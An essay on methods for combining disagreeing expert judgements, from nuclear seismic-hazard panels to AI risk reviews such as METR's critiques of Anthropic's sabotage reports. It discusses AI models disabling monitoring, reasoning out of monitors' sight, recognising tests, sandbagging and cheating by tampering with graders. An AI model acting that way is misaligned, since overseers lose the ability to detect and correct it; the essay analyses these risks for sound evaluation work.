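*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) summarises the committee's conclusion that hazard studies usually differed more because of how people had run them than because of the earth science. Sponsors had fixed the formula for combining opinions in advance, experts had argued too little face to face, and nobody was clearly responsible for the combined result.

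Earlier studies had also handled outliers badly. On one panel, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity on the scale, which means total destruction, would strike throughout the Northeast. On a panel of five with equal weights, that opinion gets 20% of the weight. Budnitz and colleagues suggest asking the panel how many specialists in the whole field would agree. If the answer is one in a hundred, the coordinator can reduce the weight to 1%, but only if the expert also failed to support the opinion with data or reasoning that the other experts found solid. In the invented example, this reduction would lower the mean from 11.2 to 2.0 in 100,000.

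### Proponents, evaluators and an integrator

SSHAC separates three jobs that earlier panels had mixed up. A proponent argues for one model and answers criticism of it. An evaluator judges all the models impartially, including any she built herself. An integrator combines the evaluations into one result and takes responsibility for it.

An expert can change roles during a study if everyone knows she is doing so. According to the NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), experts who temporarily acted as proponents have been willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and some advised against using them. Changing roles openly would be useful in AI, where many people who can judge a safety test also design such tests.

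The integrator can work with experts who disagree about earthquakes. Budnitz and colleagues write that experts can agree on a value, a probability distribution, a composite that represents their panel, or a composite that represents their whole field. They aimed for the last of these, because people who can't settle a scientific question can often agree on how divided their colleagues are.

The result must show the centre, body and range of the experts' interpretations. The centre is the best estimate, the body is the shape of the distribution around it, and the range runs from the lowest to the highest value that someone can defend. In 1998, the committee wanted this distribution to represent what the informed technical community would think if everyone in it could study the question. The NRC's later guidelines ask for "technically defensible interpretations" instead. Under the 2018 version,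 the team must leave out any interpretation it doesn't find credible, rather than give it a tiny weight to look inclusive. The NRC had already warned against such token weights in 2012.

This change matters a good deal to an expert with few allies. An integrator who represents the field gives her view little weight even if her argument is good, while one who looks for defensible interpretations can give it a lot, and can give none to a popular model that doesn't hold up under questioning. Only the later version is arbitration, since the original is closer to guessing the result of a poll of well-informed experts.

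Representing the field's views would be especially difficult for AI risk, because the integrator would first have to decide who belongs to the field. If two camps were as far apart as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, she could get almost any figure between their estimates by changing how many generalist forecasters she counted as members.

### From the first workshop to the final letter

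In a full study, a team usually does both the evaluating and the integrating. It records its judgements in a logic tree, which has a fork for each unsettled question and a weight for each branch. At one fork, for example, the team might give 70% to a fault being active and 30% to it being inactive. At the next, it might divide the weight between two estimates of the largest earthquake the fault could produce. An analyst calculates the hazard along every path through the tree and weights each result by the product of the weights on that path.

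The work goes roughly as follows:

1. The team gathers the available data and models and finds out which questions affect the hazard most.
2. At a first workshop, specialists present data and its flaws without arguing for an interpretation.
3. At a second workshop, proponents of rival models debate them, and the team questions the proponents.
4. The team builds a preliminary tree, and the analyst works out which branches contribute most to the result and its uncertainty.
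5. At a third workshop, peer reviewers challenge the preliminary tree.
6. The team finishes the tree and writes down its reasons for every weight and every omission.
7. The reviewers write a closing letter, in which they say whether the team followed the procedure and justified its judgements.

In SSHAC, evaluators spend months on data, debate and criticism before they commit to a judgement. Ordinary elicitation, as the NRC describes it, is based on the assumption that experts already know the answers and someone only has to extract them.

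The procedure also keeps some information from the evaluators. Early in a study, the analyst shows them only relative results, so they can see which assumptions matter but not how strong the predicted shaking is. A power company may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand a certain amount of shaking, and evaluators who know how close their results are to that limit may drift towards a convenient answer. The coordinator of an AI assessment could take the same precaution by telling assessors which of their assumptions matter most, but not whether the total is above the developer's action level.

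### Four levels of effort

A sponsor can choose between four levels of study, all of which aim at the same kind of distribution.

| Level | Evaluators | Contact with outside experts | Peer reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About two | Little or none, so the team relies on the literature | At least two |
| 2 | A small team | The team contacts them individually | At least two |
| 3 | A team of five or more | Workshops | Ideally five |
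| 4 | Several experts or small teams, each with its own tree | Workshops | About four to seven |

Cost and time rise most between Levels 2 and 3. Reviewers for the National Academies expected sponsors to use the full procedure almost exclusively for major critical facilities, and its best-known uses have been for such facilities. American reactor operators carried out Level 3 studies when they reassessed their sites after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and a Canadian utility commissioned one for its dams. An AI developer that wants to release a model next month could probably manage something like Level 2, with a few evaluators, calls to the main proponents, and two reviewers who see the work before it is finished.

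At Level 3 of SSHAC, the team agrees on one logic tree. At Level 4, the most elaborate version, each expert or small team builds a separate tree, and an integrator combines them, often by averaging with equal weights. But each expert must consider every model, including those she dislikes, so the integrator is averaging evaluations of all the models rather than rival theories.

Budnitz and colleagues regard equal weights as fair only if the experts are equally informed, equally credible, and either independent of one another or about equally dependent. The workshops are meant to help the experts meet these requirements. If they don't, the integrator may weight the experts unequally or, under strict conditions, remove one.

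The peer reviewers follow the study from its plan to its final report. If they came in only at the end and found that the team had overlooked an important model, the team might have to repeat almost everything. They decide whether the team has justified its weights, and they may approve a tree they would have weighted differently.

### SHELF and the impartial observer

In the Sheffield framework (SHELF), which the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed, each expert first makes a private judgement. A facilitator then shows these judgements side by side, and the experts explain their differences.

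The group has to settle on one probability distribution, but its members rarely come to agree. The facilitator therefore asks them what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing all their estimates and hearing the discussion. The facilitator plots the distribution they suggest, and they adjust it until they accept it as the observer's view. An expert who still believes the probability is 30% can agree that the observer would choose a lower figure without pretending to have changed her mind.

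This imaginary observer does much the same job as SSHAC's integrator. The facilitator runs the discussion but doesn't choose the answer, so it is harder for her to impose her own opinion. But the experts who decide what the observer would believe also hold the competing positions, so a confident expert may convince the others that any impartial person would agree with her.

### One dispute, three treatments

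Suppose Larch's developer wants to use the model as a coding agent inside the company for a year. It will add expensive controls if the chance that Larch tries to disable its monitoring is above 10%. In 2,000 test runs, Larch never tried. Three assessors disagree about what this means:

- Lena says 1%, because she thinks the tests resemble the real work.
- Marek says 10%, because in 600 of the runs Larch's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.
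- Nora says 70%, because Larch's training rewarded it for getting around obstacles, and she thinks it will treat monitoring as another obstacle.

Lena objects that an earlier model with the same training worked at the company for a year and never tried. Nora replies that it wasn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

A simple mean gives 27%, and the coordinator can calculate it without reading anyone's reasons. In a SHELF session, Marek might persuade the others that the 600 runs matter. The group might also decide that an impartial observer would take Nora's argument seriously but want more evidence for it, and settle on a best estimate of 8%. Another group could hear the same arguments and settle on 15%.

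An integrator would treat the three positions as models, question each assessor as the proponent of one, and then weight the models. Suppose she gives 50% to Lena's model, 40% to Marek's and 10% to Nora's. If she finds Nora's model indefensible, she drops it and keeps the other two in the same proportion. If she aims to represent the field and thinks one specialist in a hundred agrees with Nora, she gives Nora's model 1%.

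| Treatment | Result | Extra controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | Yes |
| SHELF (one possible outcome) | 8% | No |
| Integrator, 10% weight on Nora's model | 11.5% | Yes |
| Integrator, 1% weight on Nora's model | 5.7% | No |
| Integrator, Nora's model left out | 5.0% | No |

Even with a weight of 10%, Nora's model supplies 7 of the 11.5 percentage points. An outlier can therefore still decide the outcome under arbitration, but someone has to justify the weight she is given. Arbitration also directs attention to a claim that the developer can check. If the earlier model was in fact able to find and disable the monitoring, Nora's explanation for its good record fails, and the integrator has a solid reason to lower her weight.

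Past data are a weaker check on forecasts about AI than on forecasts about earthquakes. An expert who expects total destruction throughout the Northeast has to explain a long history in which nothing like that happened. Nora is talking about a system more capable than any before it, so the record is weaker evidence against her. An integrator who calls an argument defensible only when past data support it will exclude most warnings about new abilities. If the integrator accepts every argument that is merely consistent, the most alarming one will usually dominate the mean. SSHAC leaves the team to decide what makes an argument defensible, and much of the dispute in AI may be about that decision.

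### Who decides in AI assessments

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has powers close to an integrator's. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 edition that the chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and that the writing team, under his leadership, had full discretion over its content. The advisory panel gave only technical feedback.

The writers used this discretion mostly to describe possibilities, without saying how likely each one was. In their summary of AI progress up to 2030, they say progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. In SSHAC's terms, that gives a range but no centre or body. They drew on forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but a minister who reads the summary can't tell which of the three futures the writers consider most likely.

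The chair and contributors also take less responsibility for the result than a SSHAC team, which has to adopt its final model as its own assessment and defend it. The 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that its content doesn't necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor.

A coordinator also has power over which questions the assessors address. After consultation, the 2026 team narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI abilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. The narrower scope probably improved the analysis, but a coordinator can't make up for leaving out a question by weighing positions fairly on the others.

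METR's authors made the final decisions on the joint report it wrote with four developers. The limits on what the companies could approve protected those authors from pressure but included no method for settling disagreements among themselves.

Inside the companies, senior managers decide. Under the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI, the same people could judge how large a risk was and how much of it to accept. In nuclear safety, a SSHAC team estimates the hazard and the regulator decides whether the plant is safe enough. Separating these judgements makes the estimate less likely to reflect a desire to go ahead.

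None of these rules appears to require the coordinator to arbitrate instead of averaging. The International AI Safety Report's 2024 procedures come closest, since they call for an explanation of where experts disagree and why, but a coordinator could give that explanation without deciding between the positions. SaferAI's explicit rule for its risk models is to average. A manager with authority to decide but no method could weigh every argument carefully or simply pick the position she held before the meeting, and she would be following the rules either way.

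### Bias, capture and false authority

A coordinator who can set the weights can choose the answer. The SSHAC process allows this risk because Budnitz and colleagues blamed fixed formulas for giving groundless opinions too much weight. It tries to control the risk with written reasons, which are useful only if other people can check them. A reviewer can check the claim that "the earlier model had the same access and described how to use it", but learns very little from "Nora's argument is speculative".

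Budnitz and colleagues also urge integrators to try formulas as a check on their conclusions. A coordinator who arrives at 5% for Larch could print the mean of 27% and the median of 10% beside it and explain why her figure differs. If she can't, she should probably reconsider her estimate.

People can invent reasons after they have made up their minds, so SSHAC adds the peer reviewers. They serve as individuals and cannot speak for their employers. But the sponsor pays for the study, appoints its manager and may help find candidates to chair the review panel. Once the work begins, the sponsor can watch the workshops but cannot intervene in the science. That stops open pressure, though a reviewer who hopes for more work from the same sponsor still has a reason to be agreeable. Of the two 1980s studies, the one funded by the power companies had the lower means. The teams' different models and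 methods may explain the whole difference, but nobody could rule out the influence of money from the results alone.

The International AI Safety Report drew the secretariat for its 2026 edition from the British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, the research institute to which the report's chair belongs. Reviewers of that edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These ties don't show that anyone influenced a conclusion improperly, and developers can catch factual mistakes that others would miss. If the writers published each review comment with their response, as the IPCC does, outsiders could judge whether reviewers had influenced the conclusions improperly.

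Brundage and colleagues propose stricter safeguards for auditors of AI companies. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people would have to wait before moving between a company and an auditor. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also want ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on the companies they examine. Without these, the other rules may not achieve much.

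False authority is harder to prevent. A figure that dozens of experts have worked on for years looks reliable, but the NRC concedes that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right distribution, so confidence has to come from how the team worked and from the reviewers' approval. But a team and its reviewers could follow every step and still share a blind spot, especially if they all trained in the same small field.

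A right to publish dissent would at least warn readers, and SSHAC is weak on this point. In its 2012 guidelines, the NRC wanted peer reviewers to write consensus reports and make every effort to avoid finishing with a "minority view". This is reasonable if it leads reviewers to raise objections while the team can still act on them. But a reviewer who is still unconvinced at the end should be able to attach her reasons to the closing letter. The advisers to the first International AI Safety Report had such a right, and an AI panel that borrowed SSHAC's procedure would do well to keep that right.

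### Is arbitration more accurate than pooling?

The NRC defends SSHAC by its procedure rather than by a record of accurate estimates, which would take a long time to build. Suppose an integrator puts the yearly chance of a certain level of shaking at 1 in 10,000 for each of Livermore's 69 sites, while the mean of the experts' estimates is 1 in 1,000. The probability of 30 years without such shaking at any site would be 81% under the integrator's estimate and 13% under the mean, so that record would favour the integrator by only about six to one. This calculation treats the sites as independent, but one earthquake can shake several neighbouring sites, so the real evidence would be weaker.

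Comparisons from other fields are discouraging for a coordinator who relies on her own judgement to arbitrate. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about people's health or behaviour with predictions from formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the clinicians were substantially more accurate in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis. However, researchers had typically fitted those formulas to known outcomes, which nobody can do for AI catastrophes, so a plain mean of three assessors' guesses doesn't have the same advantage.

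A closer comparison comes from American intelligence. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported in 2018 that a prediction market, which pooled intelligence staff's opinions through prices, was more accurate than the agencies' analytic reports on the same questions. Analysts write such reports by weighing evidence and settling differences, much as an integrator does. But the reports mostly expressed likelihoods in words, which readers had to translate into probabilities. The psychologist David Mandel argued that this made the comparison inconclusive, because some of the reports' apparent error may have come from the translation.

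Neither comparison involved workshops with proponents or reviewers who followed the work throughout, so neither directly tests SSHAC or SHELF. The best argument for arbitration in AI is that a coordinator who examines reasons can find things that a formula can't, such as 1,500 crashed tests that someone counted as good behaviour. This supports checking the evidence before combining judgements, which a coordinator could do and still take a mean.

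The coordinator of an AI assessment could test the rest of the claim fairly easily. For questions that will be answered within a few months, such as how many tasks an unreleased model will solve, an integrator could write down her estimate after hearing the assessors, while an assistant calculated the mean and median of their figures. After fifty such questions, the coordinator would have a reasonable idea whether the integrator's judgement improved on the mean and median. The coordinator would still know much less about how well the integrator judges an argument like Nora's, because no test result will settle it within a few months.

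## When assessors read the same evidence differently

Suppose Omar and Petra each think there is a 10% chance that Larch is dangerous, meaning it would sabotage its developer if it saw a good opportunity. Larch then gets such an opportunity in a test and does not take it. Both assessors expect a safe model to pass this test 95% of the time, because even a safe model occasionally makes a clumsy mistake that looks like sabotage. Omar thinks a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time. Petra thinks it would pass 90% of the time, because she expects it to recognise the test and avoid sabotage.

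Bayes's rule gives the probability that Larch is dangerous after it has passed:

P(dangerous, given a pass) = P(dangerous) × P(pass, if dangerous) / P(pass)

The rule is easiest to follow with 1,000 models like Larch, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. About 855 of the safe ones pass. Omar expects 10 dangerous ones to pass as well, so he puts the chance that Larch is dangerous at 10 in 865, or 1.2%. Petra expects 90, so she puts it at 90 in 945, or 9.5%. They started with the same opinion, saw the same result and did the arithmetic correctly, yet Petra's estimate is about eight times Omar's.

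The difference comes entirely from the likelihood ratio, here the chance that a dangerous model passes divided by the chance that a safe one does. Omar's ratio is 0.10/0.95, so the pass cuts his odds of danger to about a tenth of what they were. Petra's is 0.90/0.95, so the pass barely changes her odds, and a ratio of exactly 1 would not change them at all.

### What the average leaves out

The mean of the two estimates is 5.3%. An assessor who started at 10% could reach that figure only by believing that a dangerous model passes about 48% of the time, which neither Omar nor Petra believes. A developer that sees only the 5.3% won't learn that it needs to find out whether a dangerous Larch would recognise the test. It may run the same test again, which could widen the disagreement.

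After ten clean runs, Omar's estimate is practically zero. Petra's depends on why she said 90%. Suppose she thinks eight in nine dangerous models would recognise the test every time and always pass, while the rest would pass as rarely as Omar expects. Ten passes in a row then raise her estimate from 9.5% to about 14%, because a dangerous model that always recognises the test is certain to pass all ten, while a safe model that fails one run in twenty has only a 60% chance of doing so. The two assessors' estimates have moved in opposite directions on the same ten results, and both assessors have reasoned correctly.

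Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Petra can use it to explain any good result, so Omar can fairly ask her for separate evidence that models like Larch recognise tests and behave differently when they do. But he needs evidence too, because his 10% is also a guess until someone has run this test on dangerous models.

METR and Anthropic have disagreed in similar ways since 2025. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR has often agreed with the company about how large the risk is but rejected part of the reasoning behind that conclusion.

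### October 2025: reasoning that leaves no trace

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the report by Bowman and colleagues claim by claim. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of catastrophic sabotage, and about each of nine ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe, such as planting weaknesses in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

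Anthropic supported its conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across interactions. METR accepted the first claim but only "mostly" agreed with the other two.

METR's main objection concerned hidden reasoning. Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it acts, and people or monitoring software can read that text. A long, complicated sabotage would be hard to plan without leaving signs there. But METR argued that simple reasoning about bad goals, or about being in a test, might not need writing down. Opus 4 could therefore be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not reveal. If so, clean transcripts are weak evidence for the same reason that Petra isn't impressed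 by a pass.

METR still thought this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models, and it thought Opus 4 was too limited to pose much risk anyway, so the objection lowered its confidence only slightly. In effect, METR had doubts about whether the model would try, but relied on being fairly sure that it lacked the ability. This reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable.

Some of the smaller disagreements were also about how much a piece of evidence was worth. People could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules, and Anthropic had treated this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complex plans. METR thought this was barely evidence, because gullibility and ability are largely separate. Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 would gain little by sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), since a model that seems weak gets fewer chances to sabotage anything. METR replied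 that a misaligned model might want to mislead researchers about how fast abilities were growing, or wait for a better opportunity.

METR graded each disagreement by whether it was likely to change the main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues by then, though some in the published version were new.

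### March 2026: what the tests had missed

METR agreed with the conclusion about risk in Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Its main objection was to the company's alignment assessment, which tests what the model tends to do, because evaluation awareness made METR doubt the assessment's sensitivity. A test's sensitivity is the share of bad models, or of bad behaviour, that it catches. Omar thinks the sensitivity of Larch's test is 90%, and Petra thinks it is 10%.

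Because those tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, METR suspected that there was more. A coordinator can use such misses to roughly estimate the tests' sensitivity. If users had reported ten kinds of misbehaviour and the developer's tests had caught four of them, a first estimate would be 40%. The figure for serious sabotage might be higher or lower, because testers look harder for it but a model that intended it would have more reason to hide it.

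The weeks of public use that helped to reassure METR partly answer Petra's objection. Most users aren't testing the model, so evaluation awareness alone can't easily explain its good behaviour in ordinary work. But a model waiting for a much better opportunity to misbehave would also have behaved well in those weeks.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of the report that Anthropic shared on 3 March, but METR told readers to rely on its separate review of the 11 February version, which it had received first. This is good practice because readers can see what the developer argued before anyone had criticised it.

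### May 2026: a survey of Anthropic's staff

In May, the dispute was about a staff survey, and nobody suspected the model of hiding anything. Anthropic had used the survey to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. Staff might have given much the same answers if the model had been more capable than Anthropic believed, and by Bayes's rule such answers would be weak evidence that it was not.

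One reason was the small sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one employee in ten would say the model could do a colleague's research job. A survey of 15 people would have about a 21% chance of finding nobody who said so. In a survey that size, a single answer changes the result by almost seven percentage points, so it mattered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR also wanted answers more detailed than yes or no. If an employee can say only whether the model could replace a researcher, she answers "no" whether it saves her an hour a week or does half her work. METR thought Anthropic's whole argument had a similar gap, because AI might speed up research a great deal, and add to the risk, well before it could do all of the research itself.

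The remaining objection was that people are bad at judging how much AI helps them, as METR had found in earlier research. IBM's Japanese article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* ("Does AI really make coding faster?") describes one such trial, in which METR had 16 experienced programmers do some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster. They mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown may well be out of date, but people answering any survey of this kind could make the same misjudgement.

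That trial only partly helps METR's case, though. People who overrate the help they get will probably be too quick to say that a model can replace a researcher, so if they say "no", their answer ought to count for more. METR's points about sample size and coarse questions therefore seem stronger. The point about framing is harder to judge from outside. Staff might hesitate to say "yes", for instance, if they knew it would lead to expensive safeguards.

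METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer-grained answers and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic revised the report in response. In its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR took the expected changes into account but still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The two organisations still agreed that the risk was very low, but METR based this judgement on evidence from outside the report.

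### October 2026: a higher rating

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's guide to the 186-page report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently than before, because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

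Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the first of those ratings for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with no other evidence can check whether a developer's reasons support its rating, but can do little to check the facts behind those reasons. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

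### November 2026: how much faster is Anthropic getting?

METR had far more evidence for its next assessment. From August to October 2026, it spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff to find out how close the company was to a threshold in its safety policy, the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by the time it reaches that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

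METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence its evaluators found most informative had several plausible interpretations. Both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic removed most of this evidence from the report, but the published figures show how much the results depend on what one measures.

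| Measure | Times the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| The same index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, under other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them) |
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | About 12 |

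The index combines scores from many benchmarks and is Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Most of the other assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is probably a better guide to what the benchmarks can show.

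The figure of 12, an apparent outlier, is the answer to a different question. Staff gave it in informal emoji polls on Slack, the company's chat program. It was about double what they had reported a few months earlier while using Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave the polls very little weight because staff had put little effort into answering and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. A researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more of them. But an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

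One dispute was whether progress had sped up for good or had jumped once. The AI newsletter thezvi notes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. After a single jump, later models' scores should rise at the old rate, whereas under a lasting acceleration they should rise faster. METR had scores for newer models that the public had not seen, and these made a lasting acceleration look more plausible.

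Those scores also don't show whether Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. If it was, part of the apparent doubling is only a return to normal. The benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement in research that nobody can mark right or wrong.

They also don't show what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but this estimate was subjective and very uncertain. It also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to 80,000 Hours, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it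 has lasted.

METR's own staff have disagreed about similar evidence before. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output under any standard economic model. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with him. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Programmers could check this by comparing old and new code for similar tasks, which would probably be more useful than arguing about the economic models.

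### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the true factor could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

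In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic that the chance of a catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because a warning is most useful while the risk is still low.

The evidence is much too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If one treats the later interval around 1.9 as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic could then correctly say that it probably hadn't crossed the threshold, and METR could correctly say that it plausibly had. They would disagree only about which statement a company should act on.

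The definition of the threshold is also unclear. In the newsletter article cited below, Zinner describes it as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.8 times as fast. A company that counts only AI's contribution would say it had not reached the threshold, while one that counts the total speedup would say it had. Better benchmark data would not settle which company is right.

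Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. His full statement is in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

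Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's investor filing, which bases this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

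That reading is fair, but it makes the August statement harder to interpret. If expected models can count, Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion months earlier. By the company's own explanation, no new measurement of its current models prompted the change in its position.

### Three time horizons for one model

Even a single set of test runs can support very different results. METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

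A model cheats when it gets credit for a task without doing the work, for example by finding the answer key or tampering with the program that checks its answer. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves 40 without cheating, fails 35 and cheats on 25.

| How the evaluator treats the 25 cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 40% |
| Leaves them out | 53% |
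| As successes | 65% |

The model's time horizon is below 20 hours if cheating counts as failure, and above 20 hours under either of the other rules. A model's success rate often falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in that rate can greatly change the time horizon, which is the task length at which the rate reaches 50%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest time horizon is at least 24 times the lowest.

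Each rule has some merit. An evaluator who wants to know how much honest work the model can do shouldn't give it credit for cheating. But a model that cheated may have been able to solve the task properly, so counting every such run as a failure could understate its ability. An evaluator who leaves the runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Someone worried about sabotage may care more about the cheating itself than the time horizon, because the cheating is evidence of what the model tends to do.

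So two assessors can agree about what happened in every run, and one can still report 11.3 hours and the other 270. They disagree partly over what "ability" means, which they can resolve only by choosing a definition. They also disagree over whether the model could have solved the tasks without the loopholes, which they can test by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks.

Disputes like this will probably become more common. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

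### Agreeing beforehand what a result would mean

Before anyone runs a test, the coordinator can ask each assessor how often a safe model would pass it and how often a dangerous one would. She can then use Omar's and Petra's answers to calculate what each of them will conclude from a pass or a fail.

| | Before the test | If Larch passes | If Larch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 10% | 1.2% | 67% |
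| Petra | 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

A failure would alarm Omar but not Petra. She thinks dangerous models rarely fail this test, so she would attribute most failures to clumsiness. The coordinator can therefore see before paying for the test that no result will settle their dispute.

Written predictions also make it harder for assessors to explain away a result they dislike. If Larch fails, Omar may be tempted to call the test unrealistic. He can still do so, but he will have to explain why he didn't think of it earlier. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. Because he gave a range, anyone can see that METR's estimate of about 2 is well above it, although METR would not have been surprised by 1.3.

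In its October 2025 review, METR similarly asked Anthropic to identify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it set out two separate claims to assess: that using the model would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and that AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. A high score on a research task supports the first claim but is much weaker evidence for the second. Next time, METR and Anthropic could also agree which scores would count for or against each claim.

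The same agreement should include definitions. If METR and Anthropic had settled in advance which earlier period to compare with, whether only AI's contribution counted, and how sure the company had to be, they would have had much less to disagree about in November. For a time horizon, they would need to agree on how to treat cheating before they saw the runs.

No agreement can cover everything, so the assessors should be free to depart from theirs as long as they say so and give the reason. If 1,500 of Larch's test runs turn out to have crashed, for example, nobody should stick to an interpretation that assumed they hadn't.

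### Choosing a test on which the two sides disagree

Omar and Petra need a test for which they expect different results. They disagree about how often a dangerous model would pass the original test, so researchers could train several versions of Larch to commit sabotage and give them that test. Anthropic cited trials with such models, known as model organisms, among the evidence in its pilot report.

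Omar expects each of these versions to pass with a probability of 10%, and Petra expects 90%. Every pass favours Petra by a factor of nine, and every failure favours Omar by the same factor. If six of eight versions pass, there are four more passes than failures, so the result favours Petra by 9⁴, or about 6,600 to 1. This assumes the eight versions are independent. If the researchers trained them all in the same way, the evidence is much weaker.

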